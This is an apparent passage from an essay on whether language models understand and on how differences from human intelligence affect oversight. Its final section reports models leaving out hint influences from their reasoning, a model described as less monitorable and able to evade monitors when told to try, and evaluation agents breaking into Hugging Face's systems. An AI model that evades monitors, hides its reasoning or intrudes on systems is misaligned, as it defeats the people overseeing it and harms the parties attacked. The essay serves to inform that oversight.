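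For a functionalist, a machine that behaves like a person has a mind only if it also has the right internal states, with the right effects on each other. People sometimes confuse this view with behaviourism, which holds that the behaviour is enough. Someone who believes that a friend is allergic to nuts will use that one belief when recommending a cake, choosing a restaurant or reacting to the friend's swollen lip. Block's table stores separate replies for all these conversations, with no single state behind them. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table has beliefs, however sensible its replies are.

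This makes whether a language model understands partly an experimental question. Anthropic's researchers found features for Texas in Claude that had an appropriate cause and an appropriate effect, which is the kind of evidence a functionalist looks for. But a belief about Texas would also have to affect what the model writes about cattle, elections and driving times, and change when the model gets new information.

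Rapaport's essay illustrates how hard it is to keep to outputs alone. He says that only the output matters for a verdict about intelligence, and that any "donkey work" will do as long as it leads to output that expert judges accept. Block's table would meet that standard. Yet when he lists what language models lack, he complains that they seem to revise their beliefs without having a belief-revision module, and that they predict sentences about the world without a store of true beliefs. Those are complaints about inner organisation. (He also wrote in January 2026 that models only react and can't make plans, but admitted that his list could soon be out of date.)

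Functionalists disagree about how closely a system's organisation has to match a human brain's for the system to have beliefs. If every detail has to match, the octopus has no beliefs, and perhaps no two people can share a belief. If a very loose match is enough, a thermostat might believe that the room is cold. This is the earlier problem about levels of detail, and it matters for Lawrence's conclusion because a machine with a different kind of intelligence could still understand what it reads. It could be organised enough like a person to understand while differing in memory, attention and the steps it takes to reach an answer.

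Others reject functionalism even when a system's organisation perfectly matches that of a human mind. In another thought experiment, Block imagined the population of China using radios to act as the neurons of one brain, so that for an hour the nation has the organisation of a single mind. He found it hard to believe that the nation would feel anything. Dennett's charge applies here too, since nobody can picture a billion people doing this. The example also concerns feeling, so somebody could agree that the nation feels nothing and still think that it understands Chinese.

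### Diamonds and plastic plants

The philosopher John Haugeland pointed out that "artificial" can mean either simulated or synthetic. A simulated diamond, such as one made of glass, only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Haugeland thought AI researchers were aiming for the synthetic kind of intelligence, which is manufactured but genuine.

Chemists can identify a diamond without relying on its appearance or on any one test because they know that diamond is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how quickly they conduct heat, until another gemstone, moissanite, passed the test because it also conducts heat quickly. Jewellers then added a test of electrical conductivity. Nobody has an agreed account of the structure underlying understanding that would show which further test to add. Calling an AI system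 a synthetic diamond assumes that understanding consists of a structure that engineers can build and that this system has it.

Lawrence's plastic plant analogy rests on the opposite assumption. A plastic plant doesn't grow or photosynthesise, and everybody agrees that growing is part of being a plant. If understanding depends on a living process in the same way, then a machine that only matches the results has none. Searle believed this, and said that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated sum is a real sum, since a calculator that adds 36 and 59 does get 95. Turing, Searle and Block disagreed about whether understanding is more like a rainstorm or more like a sum, so neither comparison can be evidence for an answer.

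The plastic plant analogy also goes further than Lawrence's argument needs. He concluded that the machine has a different type of intelligence, whereas a plastic fern isn't a plant at all. Comparing a cactus with a water lily would fit his reasoning better, since both are plants and they differ because only the cactus had to survive drought. But that comparison makes an assumption too, because it treats the machine as intelligent from the start.

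## Whether understanding needs a body, a world or the right inner structure

People who deny that language models understand usually think the models lack something specific. Depending on the person, this is contact with the things words stand for, a living body, or an orderly inner model of the subject. Researchers can test for some of these, but other requirements are closer to definitions of "understanding", which no experiment could confirm or refute.

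### Words and the things they refer to

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anybody could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since each definition would lead only to more characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and proposed that a system has to connect some of its symbols directly to things it can sense and recognise, and could then build the rest from those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

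The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in 2020, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander asks for help building a coconut catapult and, later, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks to fend off an angry bear. The octopus has never seen a coconut, a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer.

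The bear example has not held up as a prediction about language models. The octopus overheard two people, while a model learns from the writing of millions, who have described bears and catapults at length. But Bender and Koller's main claim doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system that receives only words has no access to that link, so by their definition the octopus wouldn't understand its own advice about the bear, even if the advice were perfect.

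One reply is that words can refer to things without each speaker having to make the connection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which other people could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since the model learned them from people who used them to refer. This seems plausible, but it wouldn't show that the model understands much, since somebody who knows only that elms are trees can refer to elms while understanding little about them.

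Another reply is that many models no longer learn from text alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a picture. This is at least part of the connection Harnad asked for. Searle would object that pictures also reach the machine as symbols. But light from the bridge reaches a person's brain only as nerve signals, so his objection works only if the two cases differ in some further way.

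Text alone also contains more information about the world than the octopus story implies, although the similarity judgements described earlier suggest that it lacks some visual information.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks AI lacks something essential. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (May 2026), he compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even when the models reached conclusions similar to people's, their justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. He concludes that a model cannot represent truth.

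This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Claude's explanation of its own addition was false, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how it reached an answer. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work suggesting that some models have internal features for how confident they are in what they know. And the doctor example is persuasive partly because medicine involves touching people. Nobody expects a historian of ancient Rome to have been there. (The historian has, however, lived among people, which probably helps a good deal in reading about Romans.)

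### Bodies and living things

Philosophers in the enactive tradition, such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, think understanding takes more than cameras. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Sugar is food only because some creatures need it. On this view, meaning starts with such needs, and a system for which nothing is good or bad has no point of view, so nothing can mean anything to it.

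*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture published in January 2025, describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, body and soul, who grows through experience and relationships and seeks the truth. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It also warns that people who equate the two may start to value human beings only for the work they can do.

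A common reply is that something can cause understanding in people without being necessary for all understanding. Most children learn to count on their fingers, but a child born without hands can still learn arithmetic. To show that a body is necessary, an enactive philosopher has to say what it contributes that nothing else could. Having something at stake is a plausible candidate, but people also understand proofs about which they have nothing to gain or lose. The philosopher then has to argue that this ability could only have developed in a life where other things did matter. That might be true, but we can only check it on living creatures.

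The computer scientist Mark Bishop argues that neither a better body nor better training would give a machine understanding if it is still only computing. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) was answering researchers who thought AI made mistakes because it had learned correlations rather than causes. In his view, computation "cannot understand anything at all", so teaching AI about causes wouldn't help. He draws on the Chinese room and on his own "dancing with pixies" argument. In the latter, he argues that if running a program were enough to produce feelings, almost any physical object would have them too, since someone could interpret its changing states as steps of the program.

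The argument about pixies concerns consciousness, not understanding. Someone could accept that no program is conscious and still think that some program understands chess. Bishop treats consciousness and understanding as things that computation can't provide. Searle went further and argued that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which makes understanding depend on consciousness. Beckmann and Queloz, and most of the others discussed below, define understanding without mentioning consciousness, so evidence that a model understands in their sense is not evidence that it is conscious.

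Bishop also wrote that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples, because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. Researchers have since been able to check this claim.

### Looking for structure inside the network

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Beckmann and Queloz start from this view, look inside neural networks for structures that make such connections, and sort what they find into three tiers.

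The lowest level is conceptual understanding, where a network connects the different forms in which a single thing appears. The example given is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It is fairly specific, since it activates most strongly only for that bridge. It also affects what the model writes. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

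The next kind is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a network links these features into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and keeps track of changes. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compared it to a crow that overhears two people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. Suppose the players find seeds on the crow's perch laid out like the board, and when they move a few, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position. Researchers did much the same with the network. They could read the state of every square from its internal activity almost perfectly, once they classified the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they altered this record, the network proposed moves that were legal only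 on the altered board.

This result can be right even though, in the Othello experiment described earlier, networks retrained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places. A network may use a record of the board to find legal moves without relying on it when learning something new. Other researchers found that even Othello-GPT used its record less reliably near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

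The highest tier is principled understanding, where a network replaces many separate facts with one rule. The example is addition on a clock with 113 hours. Just as five hours after nine is two on an ordinary clock, 55 + 71 = 13 on this one, because 126 is 13 more than 113. Researchers trained a small network on such sums without giving it the rule. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

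The researchers took the network apart and found that it was treating numbers as turns around a circle. To add a and b it combined the two turns, and then it scored each possible answer c by how close c came to the same place:

score(c) = the sum, over several circles, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is how fast a circle turns. One slow circle isn't enough, because neighbouring answers score almost the same. With 55 + 71, the right answer scores 1 on the circle with k = 1, but 14 scores 0.998. A faster circle separates those two but lets in other mistakes:

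| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

(The two speeds are for illustration, and the real network used five.) Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. The network learned this method only when training also penalised large parameters, and so penalised storing the answers one by one.

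This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's claim, since the network has a compact rule that relates all its examples. It also supports Lawrence's claim about different kinds of intelligence, because if the network understands this sort of addition, it does so in a way that hardly anybody would think of.

Someone could still object that the right inner structure isn't enough for understanding. An ordinary Othello program from the 1990s also stores the board accurately and uses it to pick legal moves, but few people would say that it understands Othello. Either the program does understand the game in some thin sense, or understanding takes more than an accurate inner model that affects behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that their network learned its model while a programmer wrote the other one, but that is a difference in how the systems got their models rather than in what they have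 now.

### Understanding in fragments

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that language models usually work this neatly. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to real rules, which run at once and jointly produce the answer. In one study they cite, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory but kept most of its ability at logic.

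Bad mechanisms can override good ones in this mixture. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but other parts of the model respond to the content and can outweigh it. So the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. People also tend to reject valid arguments with silly conclusions, but Beckmann and Queloz think the real difference is that people can override such reactions and look for a few principles that explain a lot.

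*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees. A system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, the model has stable links to the subject, and the system can use the model to predict reliably. A regularity is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and allows better predictions than chance. On this account, Block's lookup table has no understanding because it only lists data.

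One of Freeborn's demonstrations shows an intermediate case. He trained a small network to reproduce a hilly surface from 262,144 sample points. The network has only 697 parameters, so it must have compressed the points rather than stored them. But it didn't learn the formula for the surface, which fits on one line. Instead, it approximated the hills with many flat pieces joined at the edges, like a paper model. This works well where there were samples but fails further out, because the network's last flat pieces continue in a straight line while the true surface keeps rising and falling.

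Freeborn calls this fractured understanding. He thinks deep learning systems often understand parts of their subject, but that their internal variables don't match the natural ones and they rarely unify what they know under a few principles. This would explain why a system can do very well on one problem and fail on the next. He doesn't extend this conclusion to language models. He says we'd have to ask whether they understand language, and then separately whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

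### Understanding as something a system does

Richardson and colleagues think intelligence lies in the activity of working on a problem, so on their view no stored structure would be enough. They list seven features of this activity: trial and revision, staying with uncertainty, answering to other people, returning to a problem over time, responding when the material resists, judging which problems are worth solving, and being changed by the work.

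They accept that a current AI agent really responds to its material when it revises its plan after a tool returns an error. But they think that agents that keep memory files or flag ambiguities so far only display the corresponding features, and that no agent frames the problem it is solving. They also see little benefit in having several copies of a model debate each other. On average, a round of debate between similar agents doesn't change their beliefs, so it adds little to a simple vote.

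This is useful for comparing how people and machines work, but as an account of understanding it is open to the same objection as the enactive view. A strong chess player can see at a glance that a move loses the queen, without trial or revision. The player needed years of practice to acquire that ability, but understanding the position doesn't consist of that practice.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

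If a person explains a rhyme scheme clearly, we assume they can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds for language models. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

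Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A keystone works for models only if their misunderstandings are ones that people also have. Otherwise, a model can answer every question correctly without understanding the concept.

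The researchers tested understanding of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology by first asking seven models to define them. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

The researchers doubled the first figure so that guessing would score 1. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all three. But the paper mentions doubling only for classification in that comparison, so the 40% for writing and editing probably shouldn't be halved.

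The post's better objection is that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how often people would fail them. The post's author guesses less than 20–30% of the time. When the researchers added correct classifications to the keystones, the models' other answers became only modestly more reliable. The psychology examples also came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could easily disagree about those.

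A separate test avoids some of these problems by comparing a model only with itself. The model produces an example or non-example of a concept, then has to classify it in a fresh conversation. Once the doubling is undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%, so the incoherence isn't a fixed property of language models. But in another test, where each model graded its own answers to new questions, the reasoning models did no better than the others, and the post's author couldn't explain why.

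All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. A newer paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), found a similar gap in reasoning about other people. For example, a model may correctly say that a shopper picking up a sealed carton of milk doesn't know it has gone sour, then predict that the shopper will put it back. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but used this correctly only 27.5% of the time. The gap was much smaller on a second set, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at the basic one. Different prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the models had at least some knowledge that they weren't using.

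We'd expect this from a motley mix, because if one mechanism produces the definition and another handles the examples, the definition can be right when the examples are wrong. The results are strong evidence that we can infer less from a model's good explanation than from the same explanation by a person. They are weaker evidence that the model has no understanding at all, because its error rate was 28%, and a system with no grasp of the concepts would have been much closer to the 50% that guessing gives.

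### Kinds and degrees

Melanie Mitchell says in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* that the core of understanding is doing the right thing in a new situation. She and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Both usually answered ijkm. Mitchell and Lewis then changed the alphabet, for instance by swapping b and u, so that b came after t and qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but the models got worse. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The test is still a good one, because a system that has the concept of "next letter" should be able to use it in any alphabet.

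Mitchell also allows that machine understanding may differ from ours. She and David Krakauer argued in 2023 that researchers should study several modes of understanding, each with its own strengths, instead of asking whether machines have the human one. This view fits Lawrence's conclusion better than a flat yes or no. But it could become too easy to satisfy, since anyone could call a failure another mode of understanding. A mode is worth naming only if it lets us predict where the system will succeed and fail.

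Another compromise separates reasoning from understanding. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) grants that language models don't understand in a demanding sense, because they lack grounding and common sense. But it argues that when a model writes out steps, checks them and uses them to get further, this counts as reasoning, even if it began as an imitation of people thinking aloud. The paper therefore treats reasoning like the sum in the earlier comparison, where simulating the process is the same as carrying it out.

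They therefore want to retire the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and others introduced in 2021 for systems that string together likely words without regard to meaning. One of their reasons is that speech can be fundamentally unlike ours without being worse. Another is that people who think of models as parrots may underestimate them and get hurt. The second reason may justify avoiding the phrase, but it doesn't show whether the phrase is accurate.

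*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what a transformer computes. The dispute is partly about the word "reasoning" and partly about whether the written steps help to produce the answer. Their content can't have mattered much in the experiment where rows of dots worked about as well as readable steps, but it presumably matters when a model finds and corrects its own mistake.

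Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the most generous view, arguing in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI with human-level intelligence already exists. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their claim is about the level of intelligence, not its kind, so it is consistent with Lawrence's view.

The table sets these positions side by side. Chen and his co-authors, and Richardson and colleagues, make claims about intelligence rather than understanding.

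| Position | What it requires | What it says of an emulator | What could change its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad; Bender and Koller | Links between words and things outside language | No understanding from text alone | Training that ties words to perception and action |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | For reference, words learned from people who use them to refer | Its words may refer to things | Signs that it uses names in ways unconnected with how people use them |
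| Enactive philosophers | A living body with something at stake | No understanding | An artificial system that has to keep itself going |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | A whole person, body and soul | A product of human intelligence, not a form of it | No experiment, since it rests on a religious view of the person |
| Bishop | Something that computation can't provide | No understanding | A flaw in his arguments, but not better performance |
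| Beckmann and Queloz | Inner structures that connect guises, facts and principles | Some understanding, mixed with shortcuts | Evidence that the structures don't affect the answers |
| Freeborn | A compact inner model that predicts reliably | Often real but fractured in neural networks; open for language models | Networks that unify what they know, or that turn out only to memorise |
| Richardson and colleagues | Seven features of working on a problem | Matches the outputs but not the process | Tests of how people and machines work on the same tasks |
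| Mancoridis and colleagues | No misunderstandings that people never have | Passing human exams doesn't show understanding | A human comparison, or models that reliably apply what they define |
| Mitchell | Concepts that carry over to new situations | Not yet humanlike understanding | Reliable success on altered problems |
| Kempt and Lavie | Grounding for full understanding, but not for reasoning | Reasons without fully understanding | Evidence that the written steps don't help produce the answer |
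| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Human-level ability across many subjects | Already has human-level intelligence | Widespread failure at things most people can do |

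## What the difference does to human oversight

A supervisor has to decide when to check an AI's work, but can do so without settling whether the AI understands it. If AI has a different kind of intelligence from humans, experience with human colleagues will sometimes be a poor guide to when to check.

### Predicting where a system will fail

People who see a colleague do long division usually assume the colleague can also add. They make similar inferences about machines, which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their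 estimates. When they did revise them, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well.

When people infer what a model can do from its performance on one task, a better model can be more dangerous to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If the user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, they give it all three subjects in equal amounts, and it gets a third of the work wrong.

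To test real models for this problem, Vafa and his co-authors scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. The score for one question, before they rescaled it, was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α sets how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. An α of 99 suits one who has to be 99% sure. For the first user, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. For the second it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

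This reversal depends on a gap of 0.013, and the confidence figures came from a statistical model of the survey responses, not from people using GPT-4. All eight models are long out of date. But some of the failures behind the scores are still instructive. For example, Llama-2 correctly worked out where a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong. People who had seen only the first answer became more confident that it would get the second right.

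*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems people found hard than on those they found easy. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard problems, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

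In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should do a problem. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both. For ten problems of each type, that works out as follows:

| Who does the work | Expected number right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 10.1 |
| The AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do the easy problems, the AI the hard ones | 14.4 |

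Participants made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each. When the AI had a name and seemed to type out its answers, 55% then settled on the best arrangement and 34% delegated everything to the AI. When the researchers removed these humanlike features and described the AI as a "black box", 73% settled on the best arrangement and 15% delegated everything. The humanlike interface seems to have made people worse at learning what the system could do, but each group had just under 60 people, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

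People can also trust a system too little for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were useless in an understandable way, like advice on where to install a car seat when somebody had asked which one to buy. Others were stranger, like advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Among parents who saw the stranger answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Yet the chatbot was usually helpful. A person who gave such strange answers would probably be bad at the whole job, but a machine that gives them may not be.

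People's experience with an AI on one task also affects how accurate they expect it to be on the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after seeing the AI's results, so someone who should have lowered their estimate from 80% to 70% would have lowered it to about 75%.

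It is reasonable to carry expectations over from one task to another if the tasks have something in common. This becomes a problem when an AI's abilities are as uneven as those described earlier, because good grammar is weak evidence that the AI is right about, for example, whether a museum is open on Mondays.

A supervisor may have to guess what a system will choose, as well as whether it will succeed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study of such guesses, found that people expect AI to share human preferences in general and their own in particular, and that they project their own preferences onto AI about as strongly as onto other people. Lawrence had described the same habit in a public lecture, *Artificial Intelligence*. He mentioned a 1944 experiment in which people watched simple moving shapes and saw motives in them, and he warned that people assume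 computers have human objectives and constraints.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) argues that AI failures are hard to anticipate because developers train systems under different limits from those that shaped human minds. The systems have enormous memory for text and little need to act in the world, conditions no person has faced. The paper proposes measuring how much a system's constraints differ from human ones, separately from how well it performs. This measure would be useful if it predicted people's mistakes about the system, but the paper is a research plan and hasn't tested that.

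Some evidence suggests that strange errors don't bother people much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn 50 cents. People who had seen one, three or five errors bid 27, 24 and 21 cents on average. The average bid was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complicated ones, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

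The researchers suggest that people can cope with an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. For example, people can easily predict what calculators can do, even though calculators are very unlike people. In this experiment, the errors all fell at one end of a simple scale of difficulty, and participants saw a summary before they bid. Supervisors of a general-purpose model have no such scale, so the result is encouraging mostly for systems that do one well-defined job.

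### Reading a model's reasons

A supervisor who can't predict a model's mistake may still catch it by reading the model's reasoning. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers use other models to scan it for signs of trouble. But written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Claude said it had carried the one when adding two numbers, but it had used a different method.

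Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question. They might say that a professor favours answer B, or include what looks like a leaked answer key. If the model picks B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to mention a hint that encouraged them to agree with an earlier answer.

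Oversight also depends on which text the supervisor can read. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had given the answer the hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint came up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
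| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the most open of the 12 models in the first paper, which judged the full text. In the second paper, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer 92.5% of the time. A developer who can read everything would therefore judge it more honest than a customer who sees only the answer would.

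The percentages are rough. Searching for words such as "source" or "pattern" picks up uses unrelated to the hint, especially in reasoning thousands of tokens long, and misses paraphrases. Some models may also have picked the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young reports that three automatic ways of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An omission also doesn't show that a model meant to deceive anyone. Young thinks it more likely that training which rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep such details in the part people read.

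A supervisor doesn't need a model's written reasoning to be complete. If the model is planning to delete somebody's files and the plan is too complicated to work out without writing it down, the reasoning will contain signs of the plan even if it leaves out a dozen smaller influences. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes "a substantial decrease". The article also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company relies on this kind of monitoring for safety.

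OpenAI says in its safety overview that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to try. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra therefore behaves better in tests but is harder for a supervisor to check outside them.

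Some critics worry more about future models than about Astra itself. Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people couldn't read any of the steps in a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The experts weren't necessarily claiming that the loops had made Astra harder to monitor, so the drop in OpenAI's measurements may have another cause.

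### Second opinions from other machines

When a model's reasons are unclear, a company can ask another model, just as a hospital can ask another doctor. Asking a second model is much cheaper than asking a second doctor, but the second opinion is worth less if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two random picks from three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Colombian law questions described earlier, two models that were both wrong agreed 87% of the time.

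Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. A supervisor accepts any answer they agree on and checks the rest by hand.

| How the models' errors are related | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, with wrong answers picked at random | 0.4% |
| When one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and 60% of joint errors match | 3.4% |
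| Identical copies that always give the same answer | 10% |

In the middle row, agreement still lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.4%, but a supervisor who assumed independence would expect only about an eighth as many errors as there really are. In the last row, the second model makes the supervisor more confident without reducing the error rate.

People share errors too, particularly if they trained together, but a hospital's doctors usually differ from each other more than copies of one model do. A company can easily have a thousand copies of a model check each other, and they may all miss the same errors. It would do better to add checks that don't depend on another language model's output. For example, a programmer can run the code, and an accountant can compare a summary with the bank statement.

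### Keeping up with the volume

Lawrence's point about slow human communication has practical consequences when machines write to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

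At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to read all of them. Some of the files would surely take longer than 30 seconds. Nobody could have read them all while the agents were still working.

Reading a random sample is much faster but misses rare events. If 1% of the messages showed signs of trouble, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and reading it would take two and a half hours. If only ten of the 70,000 messages showed them, the chance would fall to about 4%. A supervisor could instead have a model search every message, which would be fast enough but would bring back the problem of shared errors.

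### System Zero

In the cases so far, the supervisor has had something to check. Lawrence was also worried about machines whose influence people don't notice. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and largely unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In his 2017 paper, Lawrence added "System Zero" for software that learns from data about people and influences them through System 1.

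A news feed shows how this works. The software records what people click and predicts what they will click next. The company tries small variations on millions of users and keeps whichever version gets more clicks. Users see more of what they respond to without thinking, including stories that confirm their prejudices, and their clicks become the data for the next round. Nobody has to plan this or know about it. Lawrence calls such a system "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to". In his lecture he gives the smaller example of picking up his phone to check an appointment and ending up reading something on the internet.

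A human in the loop would do little here. A reviewer could approve every story in the feed, since each might be accurate and harmless, and still miss the effect on users of seeing only those stories for a year. To find it, somebody would have to compare large groups of users over time and question the objective the company is training for.

Lawrence supports this with an analogy more than with evidence. The paper doesn't measure how much feeds change anyone's beliefs, and "below people's notice" is a bit too strong, because plenty of people notice when they have wasted an hour on a feed. A chatbot is easier to notice than a ranking, because users know they are talking to it. But if a developer rewards a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, training can favour flattery for the same reason that the feed favours agreeable stories.

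### What human language gives a supervisor

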